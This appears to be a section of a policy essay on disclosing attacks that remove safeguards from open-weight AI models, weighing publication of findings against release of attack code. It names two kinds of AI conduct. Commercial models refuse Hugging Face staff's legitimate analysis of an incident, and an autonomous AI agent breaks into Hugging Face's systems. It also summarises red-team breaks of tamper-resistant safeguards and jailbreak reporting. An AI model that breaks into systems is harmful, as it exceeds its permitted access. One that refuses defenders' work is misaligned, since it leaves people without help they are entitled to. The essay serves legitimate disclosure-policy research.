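Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues brought this custom to machine learning in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They studied defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The designers of these defences claimed that they worked even against an attacker who had the model's weights. That attacker knows as much as someone who downloads an open-weight model, but alters only the input.

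In 2017 almost no designers tested their defences against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks built to beat one particular defence. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether defences tested this way worked. They picked thirteen that ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS had accepted, so independent reviewers had judged each one sound. They picked only one defence per idea and reported on every defence they picked.

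For each defence, the team read the paper for signs of weakness, studied the source code, wrote down their guesses and tried attacks until one worked. They broke all thirteen using techniques that other researchers had already published. Most of the defences gave no more protection than an ordinary model had. The team expected one defence to survive because it looked so well tested. Its designers had reported that one version still classified 30 per cent of altered images correctly, but the new attack cut that to 11 per cent.

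Access to one team's code let Tramèr and colleagues discover that the team had tested its defence with its own version of a standard attack, which left out a step. The team's paper did not mention the omission. Tramèr and colleagues then used their own attack to reduce the defence's accuracy to zero on a common set of test images.

Before submitting their paper, the researchers wrote to the designers of all thirteen defences and offered to send code or altered images so that the designers could check the results. Twelve teams confirmed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply. The researchers then released the code for every attack.

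Tramèr's team also had to defend that choice in writing, because NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, had begun that year to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, as *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) recounts. They wrote that they had notified the designers first and believed no system in use relied on any of the thirteen defences. They accepted that someone might use their methods against another system, then or later, and called this unavoidable. They were confident that the paper would help designers far more than it would help a malicious person, but they gave no evidence for this.

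### Proving that a safeguard fails

A developer who believes a safeguard will survive retraining may release a model it would otherwise have kept private, and a policymaker may accept the safeguard as sufficient protection. Qi and colleagues warn that flawed tests can give both a false sense of security. They note that policymakers, including NIST, had already begun to suggest durable safeguards to manage the risks of open-weight models.

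Their experiments show why such a claim is hard to settle without running the attack. They repeated the makers' own attacks several times on the protected models the makers had put online, to allow for chance differences between runs. Tamirisa's team had reported that two of the attacks on its TAR safeguard failed completely. Qi and colleagues found that the best of five runs brought the model's score on biosecurity questions back above 60 per cent, close to that of the unprotected model. The original figures still fell within the range of the new runs, so Tamirisa's team had reported a real result, but an attacker who tried again could do much better.

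Qi and colleagues also got different results when they wrote their own software for the same attacks. Readers who have both programs can run them and look for the difference, whereas written descriptions alone would not show which result to trust. This is a good reason to share code, but it leaves open who should receive it. Tramèr's team convinced twelve groups of designers by contacting them privately, and Qi's team consulted the makers of both safeguards before publishing. Making the code public also lets people whom neither side chose check the result, which matters most when the designers reject it or don't reply.

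Some of the corrections needed no attack code. Tamirisa's team had tested TAR against 28 attacks and reported the average as its main result. The team's own paper showed that two of the attacks largely broke the safeguard, but these had little effect on the average, and 20 of the 28 were variations on one method. TAR had also badly damaged the model. Qi and colleagues found that the model's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 74 per cent to about 5 per cent, and that it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" A developer deciding whether to adopt TAR would want to know this, and publishing it doesn't help an attacker.

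### Saving defenders time

Lent and colleagues argue that attackers can spare the time to rebuild a published method but defenders often cannot. Criminals and government hackers have strong reasons to turn a newly described flaw into a working attack. The people protecting a system are already busy with alerts, incidents and maintenance and may be slow to build a test from a written description. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of the widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure.

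They therefore advise researchers to release proof-of-concept code "when appropriate", and to explain in the paper if they don't. They don't say when that is. They also suggest that authors who withhold the code should ask whether to publish the attack at all. This advice discourages papers that describe the failure but keep the method private.

The Rapid7 figure shows how quickly attackers move once a flaw is public, but not that published code helps defenders keep up. Someone who favours secrecy could cite the same figure as a reason to publish less.

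The benefit of publishing the code also depends on what defenders can do with it. A company's security staff can run proof-of-concept code for a software vulnerability against their own servers, then patch the vulnerable ones or take them offline. Someone who runs an attack on an open-weight model learns that the safeguard fails, which they would usually have known from the published finding, and cannot fix the copies other people hold. The code does save time for people who design safeguards or test models before release. It also helps a firm that has altered a model for its own product check whether the published result still applies.

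Lent and colleagues write that malicious hackers "will always make time" to rebuild an attack, but that can be true only of hackers with the skill to rebuild it.

### Secrecy and false confidence

"Security through obscurity" means protecting a system by hiding how it works or where it is weak. Lent and colleagues report that most security researchers reject it. Secrets are hard to keep, a hidden flaw makes people feel safer than they are, and secrecy conflicts with openness in science.

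Attacks on open-weight models are especially hard to keep secret, because anyone can download the weights and experiment in private. Other experts may also be working on the same idea. In his essay *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) describes finding a way to copy part of a closed OpenAI model. Another group discovered the attack independently and published it a week after his team did.

These are good arguments against staying silent, but publishing the finding without the code would address most of them. Once people know that a safeguard fails, they no longer have a reason to trust it, whether or not the code is public. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, developers should plan for attackers who have the code, since someone may write or leak it, but the principle doesn't oblige researchers to publish it.

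The cipher comparison is also imperfect, because a tamper-resistant safeguard has no secret key. Everything that protects the model is in the weights the attacker already has.

Even so, a finding without code can leave some false confidence in the safeguard. A developer with a product to sell may dismiss a brief report as a laboratory result that nobody could reproduce, much as software companies once ignored private warnings. Working code makes the attack much harder to dismiss. Demonstrating the attack to an outsider could have a similar effect, but only if the developer and the public trust that person's word.

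### Attacks for testing later defences

Designers can test a new safeguard only against attacks they can run. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that earlier papers on breaking defences had contributed to poor testing, because most showed only the final, successful attack, not how the researchers had found it. Designers then often reused an old attack without adapting it to their own defence and concluded that the defence was strong. Tramèr's team therefore published its initial guesses and failed attempts as well as the attacks that worked.

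Carlini, who co-wrote both that paper and the one by Qi and colleagues, holds a broader version of this view. In March 2025 he left Google DeepMind, partly because its leadership had made it harder to get papers approved. Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, wrote that the science of security and flaws in machine learning "should be open by default". He argued that researchers need to learn from one another because they still have much to learn and little time. The phrase "by default" allows exceptions, and he was writing about publishing research in general, which doesn't necessarily include releasing all the code.

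Shared code such as *TamperBench* gives designers a common starting point, but Tramèr and colleagues warn against using old attacks as templates, because for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. A designer who runs published code and sees it fail has learned little about what a new attack would do. They recommend treating old attacks as a basic check and putting most of the effort into a new attack on the defence's weakest point. They also doubted that software could do this job. The best automated attack tool of the time had covered four of their thirteen defences, and it only partly broke two that they had broken completely. They were writing about image classifiers in 2020, and automated tools have improved since.

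The argument from later defences therefore favours publishing the reasoning behind an attack more than the code. The script lets a designer repeat the old attack, but understanding why the safeguard failed lets them build a new one. A detailed account of that reasoning is close to a recipe, the rung on the ladder of disclosure that first reaches skilled hobbyists. Withholding only the code keeps most of the benefit, but also gives those hobbyists most of what they need.

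### When people rely on the safeguard

The main objection to following Tramèr's example is that the thirteen defences he attacked had no users, whereas a paper that breaks a safeguard on a popular open-weight model could affect millions of existing copies. Supporters of publication acknowledge this difference. Carlini recalls that when he began attacking machine learning models in 2018, almost nobody used them, so he told the designers and then published. He says he is considerably more careful about disclosure now that people use the technology everywhere.

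Carlini decides when to publish mainly by asking whether anyone can fix the flaw. If the owner can, he reports it privately and waits, as when he gave OpenAI 90 days to respond to an attack that extracted training data from ChatGPT. He prefers to publish at once if nobody can fix it, because a delay gives more people time to rely on something broken. His extreme example is a method for decrypting AES. Engineers could switch to a new cipher, but anyone who had saved old encrypted files could use the method to read them.

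He applied this rule to Glaze, a tool that artists were already using. It adds faint changes to their pictures before they post them online, so that a model trained on the pictures will learn badly. Carlini and his co-authors found that people could remove the changes. The makers of Glaze could improve the tool, but they could not protect pictures that artists had already posted. He sent the makers a draft to check for errors, but did not wait for a fix. He argued that with each day of delay, more artists might post pictures that someone could later use to train a model.

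Glaze is the best reply to the objection because it shows that having users can make publication more urgent. Tamper-resistant safeguards are similar in one way, since nobody can repair the copies already released. If developers are about to release more models with the same broken safeguard, waiting to publish lets the harm grow.

The comparison is weaker because the two cases have different victims. An artist who learned that Glaze had failed could avoid further harm by no longer posting pictures. The victims of a misused language model could be anyone, and they cannot protect themselves by reading the paper. Publication helps them only if it changes what developers or governments do. Few artists would have needed software for removing Glaze's protection, since knowing that it had failed was enough.

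Carlini himself once kept a flaw from the public for four years, when publishing it would have protected nobody. As a student, he found a way to change other students' enrolment in his university's computer system. The attack would have been easy to copy, and a repair would have taken a long time because the people who built the system had left. Students could not stop using the system, and no other university was likely to adopt it. A broken safeguard on a released model is similar in that existing copies will stay vulnerable. But other developers may well adopt the same safeguard, so someone needs to tell them that it fails.

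A second reply applies to the two safeguards that Qi and colleagues broke. Their developers had built both on Llama models that Meta had already released, so someone who wanted the biological knowledge that TAR suppressed could download the original Llama 3 model instead of using the attack. The published code therefore gave misusers little or nothing new from those models, and the paper gave other developers an early warning. Researchers who break a safeguard while it is still a prototype can make the same case for releasing their code.

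Researchers cannot argue that attack code adds little risk once a developer releases a more capable model only in protected form. People would have no unprotected original to download, so working attack code could give them abilities they could not easily get elsewhere. The researcher would still have good reason to publish the finding quickly, before other developers copied the safeguard. To justify releasing the code as well, the researcher would have to argue that independent checks and better tests were worth the help it gave to people who could not have written it themselves.

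## The case for publishing the finding and holding back the working method

A researcher who cannot justify releasing the code can still publish the finding, with enough evidence to correct a false claim of safety, and keep the method and code private. Most of the theory behind this position comes from Shevlane and Dafoe, though they don't recommend it as a general rule. In 2020 they set out the factors on the attackers' and defenders' sides that a researcher should weigh before deciding how much to release. They wrote about AI research in general, but these factors also apply to broken safeguards.

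They ask only whether a publication will increase or reduce deliberate misuse, and they advise researchers to compare options for how much to release. The choice matters more when the potential harm is greater, whether publishing would increase misuse or reduce it.

### What attackers gain

Shevlane and Dafoe start with counterfactual possession, the chance that someone would have obtained the knowledge without the publication, either by discovering it alone or by learning it from another attacker. They warn against judging this by the most capable attackers. In an earlier debate about text-generating models, people asked whether hostile states needed the published research, since they might employ researchers who could do the work themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that many other wrongdoers have less skill and computing power, and that a person who can rebuild a model from a paper might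 never have had the idea behind it.

Whether withholding the method for breaking a safeguard helps depends on the attacker's skill, since experts may well find it themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove a safeguard, and treats highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. A method can also be familiar in one circle and unknown in another. Shostack + Friends Blog (2004) described information about computer flaws as moving through a public market, a restricted market for official sharing and an underground market. Publication puts a method in the public market, where anyone can get it.

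Attackers must also be able to use what they read, so Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether they will notice and understand the research, and how much else they need to apply it. A person with attack code needs little else to remove a safeguard, but may need equipment and expert knowledge to do serious harm with the unprotected model.

Defensive research can also help attackers. In 2019 a University of Washington team built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, to help people defend against such text. The team found that once a detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with the detector could therefore use it to select text likely to evade detection.

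### The middle band of skill

Counterfactual possession and the ability to apply a method together define the "Goldilocks zone", or middle band of skill. For any one person, the gain from publication is roughly

gain = P(can apply the published method) − P(would have had it anyway)

where P is a probability. The figures below are invented to show the pattern, and are percentages.

| | Novice | Skilled hobbyist | Expert |
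|---|---|---|---|
| Would have had the method anyway | 0 | 5 | 80 |
| Could apply a published recipe | 1 | 60 | 95 |
| Could apply published code | 30 | 80 | 96 |

In this example, the recipe raises the novice's chances by 1 percentage point, the hobbyist's by 55 and the expert's by 15. Releasing the code as well adds 29 points for the novice, 20 for the hobbyist and 1 for the expert.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe two cases that widen the band of people who gain from a publication. In the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so even very capable people gain from reading about it. In the "script kiddie case", named after security slang for people who run other people's attack programs, the exploit code is so easy to use that people with very little expertise gain too. A single paper can contain both kinds of knowledge. The insight most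 helps capable people who would not quite have reached it themselves, the code most helps less capable people, and trained weights help those who cannot afford the computing.

What a researcher should withhold depends on what is new in the attack. If the attack rests on a surprising idea, a description of the method is sensitive because it helps even strong researchers. Much of the published software instead applies a familiar technique with care. In those cases the idea adds little, and releasing the code does more to increase the number of people who can carry out the attack.

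### What defenders gain

A warning adds nothing if defenders already know about the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe say this happens when a technology has a single, obvious route to misuse. Learning about a particular failure is valuable when a system could fail in many hidden ways. Defenders already know that retraining removes ordinary refusals, so another paper showing this would warn almost nobody. But if a paper showed that a new safeguard fails against attacks its makers claimed it would resist, it would warn anyone planning to rely on that safeguard, even without the code.

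Shevlane and Dafoe then ask how many more people will work on a solution after disclosure. A software company has good reason to assign staff to a flaw in its own product. The few teams that design tamper-resistant safeguards are the most likely to work on a broken one.

A fix may also be impossible. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a superficial change could remove the weakness and whether defenders could at least detect the attack. Neither is possible for a model already released with open weights.

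Later models may have better protection. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, describes tamper resistance and unlearning as promising but early-stage and technically demanding. It gives TAR as an example, more than a year after Qi and colleagues published their results on TAR's failures along with their code, which suggests that even full publication may not quickly change how people describe a safeguard.

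*Fool's Gold* (2026) tests a different kind of defence, which trains models to give flawed answers once someone removes their refusals. Across eight models, 51 to 90 per cent of the answers to hazardous requests then contained fatal flaws, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in unprotected models under attack. Repeated questioning still recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3 per cent of the tested prompts on one model, and for a larger share on some others. The paper doesn't claim a universal barrier, and its tests mainly covered attackers who had no independent source of verified information.

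Finally, Shevlane and Dafoe consider the cost of spreading a fix, which is where a released model differs most from ordinary software.

| Factor | Ordinary software flaw | Broken safeguard on a released model |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have the knowledge anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Experts probably would; less skilled people probably would not |
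| Can attackers apply it? | Some exploit code needs very little expertise | Attack code brings in weaker hobbyists and abler novices, but large models still need costly hardware |
| Who will work on a fix? | The maker, often with outside help | Mostly the designers of later safeguards |
| Does a fix exist? | Usually, and often within weeks | None for existing copies, and an uncertain one for later models |
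| What does it cost to spread? | Little, because updates are often automatic | No developer can force a fix onto existing copies |

Protection against a model stripped of its safeguards may have to come from outside AI. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and hard to change. Nuclear weapons are an even clearer case, because a blueprint for a centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

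The finding is useful to more people than the method. A bank's fraud team may need to know that criminals can obtain a capable model that no longer refuses requests, but the steps for removing the refusals won't help the team prepare. Safeguard designers do need those steps, but there are few enough designers for a researcher to contact them privately.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They call their analysis preliminary and caution that it leaves out every benefit unrelated to security, including scientific progress, economic growth and civilian control of science. They add that open research helps outsiders see some of what laboratories are doing and hold them accountable. A researcher could accept that attack code slightly increases misuse and still publish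 it for these reasons.

### A lock flaw with no cheap repair

Shevlane and Dafoe's closest example to a broken safeguard is a flaw in door locks. Many offices, schools and apartment buildings have locks that each open with their own key and with a master key. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Labs, found that anyone with access to one lock and its ordinary key could make the master key, cheaply and without leaving evidence. Blaze (2003) warned in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* that no simple or completely effective countermeasure existed "short of replacing a master keyed system with a non-mastered one". A software company can often repair its product over the internet, but people would have had to change these locks building by building.

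Blaze spent several months quietly giving the details to lock specialists, police and security experts. He went public in January 2003, after seeing evidence that they were circulating underground. His notice directed readers to a video demonstration available only to qualified security professionals, but his public research paper explained the method. Marc Weber Tobias, who had written a police reference book on locks, gave instructions and materials to a 15-year-old, who made a master key. The teenager was in the middle band, able to follow the method but unlikely to have invented it.

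Blaze defended his decision in *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003). He had learned that the industry had known of the weakness for more than fifty years without warning its customers. Several lock designs resisted the attack but had failed commercially because buyers did not know the risk. Most of the angry locksmiths who wrote to him complained that everyone already knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. In *Locks and Full Disclosure*, the security writer Bruce Schneier added that criminals also shared such techniques. In 1994 a thief had made a master key to a series of safe-deposit boxes and stolen jewels worth $1.5 million.

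The secrecy that Blaze criticised covered the finding as well as the method. A plain warning, without instructions for making the key, could have led customers to choose better locks. But some locksmiths insisted that the attack could not work, and the published method let anyone prove them wrong. The case is less useful for judging released models, because a building owner can replace a lock, though at some expense.

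### "Someone else will publish it soon"

Researchers who publish a risky method sometimes argue that another group would soon have published it, or that earlier papers already contain most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave both arguments out of the decision and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten teams each expect the other nine to publish, all ten may publish, and each can truthfully claim that its paper made little difference.

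Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to assess the family of methods a paper belongs to, not just the paper itself. Code that adds little risk today, like that of Qi and colleagues, may later help someone adapt the attack to a stronger model that its developer releases only with tamper-resistant safeguards.

The question is hard to act on because no institution can impose one rule on every researcher, and a team that holds back alone may lose recognition while the method appears anyway. A rule also cannot undo earlier releases. Withholding software that is already in a public toolkit protects nobody, so the argument is most persuasive for a new attack. Researchers can also disagree about what the rule should be. Carlini, for example, thinks this science should be open by default across the whole field.

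### Earlier work on when secrecy helps

Shevlane and Dafoe drew on research into the same dilemma outside AI. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises a 2004 article by the legal scholar Peter Swire. He reconciled two conflicting slogans, "there is no security through obscurity" from computer security and "loose lips sink ships" from the Second World War, by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Disclosing open-source software mainly helps defenders, and disclosing military secrets mainly helps attackers. When a disclosure helps both a great deal, the difficulty is sharing the information with defenders alone. News that a safeguard fails fits the open-source case fairly well, while working attack code is closer to the case where both sides gain.

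Swire also argued that secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can easily try again and learn from each attempt. Anyone who has downloaded a model can attack it as often as they like, so a developer gains little by hiding how its safeguard works. But withholding the attack code may still stop a novice who cannot carry out even one attempt alone.

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, argue that a government should release information that terrorists could use if society can make better use of it. For example, public reports on weak defences at American nuclear power plants helped to overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. They explain that a company spends too little on protection when it would not pay the full cost of an attack. A chemical plant's owner, for instance, would pay for repairs but probably not for all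 the neighbours' medical care.

The developer of an open-weight model is in a similar position, because it probably won't pay for most of the harm that strangers do with downloaded copies. Publishing the finding puts pressure on the developer, and publishing the code adds more mainly when the developer denies the finding. Shapiro and Siegel also warn that much scientific information does not divide neatly into safe and dangerous parts. Some attacks are so simple that an expert could work out the method from a one-sentence description.

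### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI carried out the first prominent experiment with partial release in AI. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible text, but at first held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. OpenAI called the plan a "staged release" and an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November.

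Critics of the delay also drew on practices in computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the model to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised the delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When he later released his team's model, he said that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

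Shevlane and Dafoe object to the way both sides used the comparison with software flaws. Delaying disclosure of a software flaw helps because the maker can write a patch in the meantime, but there is no similar fix for the public's willingness to believe what it reads. When OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have worked, or few people may have wanted to misuse the model, so the experiment settled little. OpenAI was also withholding the model itself, whereas someone who breaks a safeguard would be withholding a way to alter a model that is already public.

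### Sharing the method with a few people

A researcher can withhold a method from the public and still give it to people who need it, most simply by releasing it on request. The Grover team published its code, but for several months researchers had to email the team for the larger model's weights. Owiredu-Ashley handles the prompts in *ADVERSA* in much the same way. This is easy to set up, but authors have to decide who is a genuine researcher, often from little more than an email.

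In vetted sharing, the researcher first picks people with a reason to know, such as safeguard designers, then sends them the method under agreed conditions. Blaze did something similar with the lock specialists and police. Researchers can also publish defensive tools while keeping the attack private, which Shevlane and Dafoe suggest as a way to give a release a defensive bias. For a broken safeguard, that could mean publishing a test that shows whether a protected model has regained hazardous knowledge, but not the software that restores that knowledge.

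An independent party can also rerun the attack, so readers need not rely on the researcher's word. The researcher gives the software to the checker in confidence. The checker downloads a fresh copy of the protected model, runs the attack and measures the result with its own questions. Because the weights are public, the researcher cannot substitute a weaker model. The checker can then state which model it tested, whether the safeguard failed and whether the model remained useful. USENIX's confidential review of research software offers part of this service, and a government body that already tests models could offer it for papers not submitted to conferences.

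The checker must do more than run the researcher's program, because running it again would repeat any mistakes in the code. A careful checker would also read the code and, if possible, write a separate version of the attack, as Qi and colleagues did. That takes time, skill and funding.

### Checking, gatekeeping and leaks

Even with a checker, most outsiders have to take the result on trust, and they lose the details they would need to learn from it. Shapiro and Siegel describe a similar loss in published case studies of terrorist finance, where the publishing organisations remove details that link transactions to particular groups and times. Terrorists learn less, but analysts cannot work out how a group's circumstances shape its finances. A safeguard designer who reads only that a protection failed may not know what to change. Researchers can share the method privately with designers they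 know about, but this does not help newcomers who might have better ideas.

Gatekeeping also favours insiders. A well-known laboratory can get restricted material more easily than a student or an independent researcher in a country where the author has no contacts. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American security officials, and some were still complaining about inadequate sharing in 2009, more than seven years into efforts to improve it. The local police who most needed information about terrorist threats often lacked the clearance to see it. Worse, the people who hold the secret may profit from their customers' ignorance, as in the lock industry.

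A related problem hampered defenders in July 2026, after an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. The commercial providers were restricting a service rather than withholding a research method, but the case shows that a barrier meant for attackers can also stop defenders when they urgently need help. Hugging Face still recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models, with a vetted self-hosted model as a fallback. By analogy, a researcher who restricts attack code should arrange access for defenders before an emergency.

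Restricted material can also leak. Within months, there was evidence that Blaze's details had reached the underground, and Schneier told the locksmiths that "Attackers don't abide by secrecy agreements." Each new recipient might copy the files or store them carelessly. The risk is smaller when a checker handles the code on one secure machine than when dozens of researchers receive it by email.

Secrecy is useful even if the method later leaks. The delay keeps the method from most novices and hobbyists and gives developers time to drop the broken safeguard from their next release. But leaked code may reach attackers before it reaches defenders outside the trusted group, who still have only the finding. Once there is good evidence that the method is circulating among attackers, secrecy mainly disadvantages those defenders, and the researcher has the same reason to publish it that Blaze had.

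## The case for warning developers and model hosts first

A researcher who finds an attack can warn the model's developers and hosts before publishing it. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. Developers cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded, so supporters of early warning have to show that the other steps in the process justify delaying publication.

### How coordinated disclosure works for software

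The researcher reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it. They agree on an embargo, often of a few months, while the maker writes a patch. After the maker releases the patch, the researcher publishes the flaw along with advice on protecting against it. The embargo has an end date so that the maker can't bury the report by ignoring it.

A flaw in a shared component can affect dozens of companies, and the researcher may not know who they are. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled such cases since 1988. Its staff identify the affected vendors, send them the details, help set the embargo and then publish an advisory. They can also issue a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in the standard public catalogue.

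Open-source projects disagree about when an embargo should start. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, it starts only when developers have a fix, which they will hold back for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. On a private mailing list for companies that distribute Linux, the embargo starts with the first message, whether or not a fix exists. For model weights, a fix may never come, so an embargo that starts only when there is a fix may never begin.

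### The step that fails for downloaded weights

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, explain that fixing a flaw in a model may mean retraining it, changing its design or redefining what it is for. A developer can make these changes in a later version, but not in the copies people already have.

In *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), a team that built a tool for detecting models adapted to produce child sexual abuse material asks researchers to report weaknesses privately and encourages them to publish once a patch has reached every current user. The team can confirm this because it knows which organisations run the tool. The developer of an open-weight model can't reach everyone who has a copy, so an embargo on the same terms would never end.

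The full sequence works before release. If a developer gives outside testers a model whose weights are still private, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, a fix can reach every copy. After release, the researcher needs another reason to delay publication.

### What a warning can still change

The best reason to warn a developer first is usually that it can still change its next model. A developer that learns a safeguard has failed can replace it in the next release, postpone the release, or stop claiming that the safeguard resists tampering. The developer could do most of this after reading a public paper, but private notice gives its staff time to reproduce the attack before attackers learn of it. Early warning helps little if the developer has no new model coming or has already abandoned the safeguard.

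The safeguard's designers are often a separate academic team, and other developers may be about to adopt their method. The designers can check the result and put a correction where people find the method, such as on the model's download page.

A model host doesn't need the attack code to add a warning to the download page or prepare for copies with the safeguards removed.

Only some companies that build products on the model need a warning. Outsiders cannot retrain a copy that a company runs on its own servers, so a company using the model unaltered faces little risk from the attack. A company that has fine-tuned the model for its customers may have weakened the safeguard by accident and should test its version. If the safeguard is weaker, the company can add filters or switch models. Lent and colleagues note that most language models are fairly easy to replace.

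They also give an example of a warning that was useful without a patch. After researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a large public set of images used to train AI models, its makers took it offline. Companies that had trained models on it could not fix them by changing a few lines of code, but the warning let them make an informed choice between retraining and accepting the risk.

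One objection to warning developers and hosts first is that sometimes nobody can act on the warning. Lent and colleagues borrow a hypothetical case of a flaw in a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Researchers who find the flaw must decide whether patients would be better off knowing. A researcher who breaks the safeguards on an open-weight model is in a similar position if the small group that released it has disbanded. Carlini's rule is to publish at once when nobody can fix a flaw. That seems right for the finding, since waiting only prolongs misplaced trust in the model. The rule is less convincing for the attack code, because publishing the code doesn't help anyone stop relying on the model.

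### Whom to tell, and how

When coordinated disclosure is possible, Lent and colleagues advise researchers to contact the relevant parties 60 to 90 days before publishing and to say in the paper that they did so. For open-weight models, they ask for a "best-effort" attempt to alert the developer or the hosting platform. For a model made by a small group, they suggest emailing the group or opening an issue where the model is hosted, such as on GitHub or Hugging Face.

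Issues on a public project page are usually visible to everyone, so describing the attack in one publishes it. It is safer to use the issue to ask for a private contact. Lent and colleagues observe that personal correspondence doesn't scale. A team that tests one attack on twenty models may need to hold twenty separate conversations.

Cattell and colleagues address a different problem, which is that a broken safeguard may not count as a vulnerability. The organisation that manages the CVE catalogue defines a vulnerability as a weakness that harms a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Someone who strips the safeguards from their own copy of a model arguably harms none of these in anyone else's system. Cattell and colleagues propose a broader term, "flaw", for unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design, with its own reporting process and catalogue.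 Developers would set out that intent and scope in the model card, the document that describes a model and its intended uses.

Under this definition, the developer's claims determine what researchers can report. If the developer states in the model card that a safeguard will survive a certain amount of retraining, a successful attack within that limit exposes a flaw. If the developer makes no such claim, it can reply that everyone expects retraining to remove refusals. A developer could avoid reports by making vaguer claims, but it would lose the benefit of advertising a strong safeguard.

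Cattell and colleagues add that a report about a model must be statistically sound, because models make mistakes even when they work as intended. For a tampering attack, this means reporting how many times the researcher ran it and how often it succeeded. Qi and colleagues' repeated runs against TAR show why this matters.

The existing system for disclosing software vulnerabilities could accommodate failed safeguards, at least in part. When the security company Skylight Cyber found a way around a machine-learning malware detector made by Cylance, CERT/CC issued a public vulnerability note, although the flaw got no CVE number.

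Longpre and Appel suggest creating a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports to everyone involved in supplying a model, including model hubs, app developers and government agencies. It would tell the public after a delay, set the length of that delay for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend it. Including hubs matters for open-weight models because a hub may be the only party still distributing the model.

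### FLARE-AI

The closest thing to such a centre so far is FLARE-AI, an open-source website that turns one form into a standard report for many recipients. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built it after comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations.

They found that the 12 systems had little in common. Their forms ranged from seven fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The four forms run by AI developers accepted reports only about the developer's own products. None of the 12 systems belonged to Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek, whose open-weight models are widely used.

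FLARE-AI accepts reports of any flaw in any general-purpose AI system. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 24 more. The website suggests recipients based on the model named. Reporters can choose among these or download the report and send it privately, and by default the site keeps no copy. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, whose experts will review reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

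A researcher can use FLARE-AI to report a broken safeguard on an open-weight model. Hugging Face, the largest host of such models, helped develop it. But Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread from a model to versions fine-tuned from it, which is how a weak safeguard in a popular release reaches the many models built on it. They also suggest sending reports to public incident databases, which a researcher under embargo would need to leave out.

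It is also too early to rely on the website to deliver reports, so a researcher should still contact the developer directly. When Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the launch in July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, they described the site as a demonstration that sent reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

### Firms that ignore or bury reports

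Early warning depends on someone at the company reading the report and acting on it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 96 of them (36 per cent) offered no way to report a flaw.

| Group | Companies | Approach to reports of AI flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | State which AI flaws they accept; typically model developers |
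| Silent | 115 | Accept security reports but do not mention AI flaws; typically makers of generative AI apps |
| Restrictive | 103 | Reject AI reports or have no channel; often data science companies |

Piao and colleagues found that even among policies that discussed AI flaws, only 27 per cent accepted reports of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals. By comparison, 90 per cent accepted reports of model extraction, the copying of a private model. Companies seem more willing to hear about threats to their own property than about harmful answers. The audit didn't cover attacks that retrain an open-weight model, but a company that rejects jailbreak reports seems unlikely to accept reports of these attacks.

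Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that reporting can go wrong even at companies with an established channel. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research organisation, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, the group behind the Safety Gap Toolkit. They write about jailbreaks of leading, mostly closed models, whose developers can usually fix the problem once they know about it.

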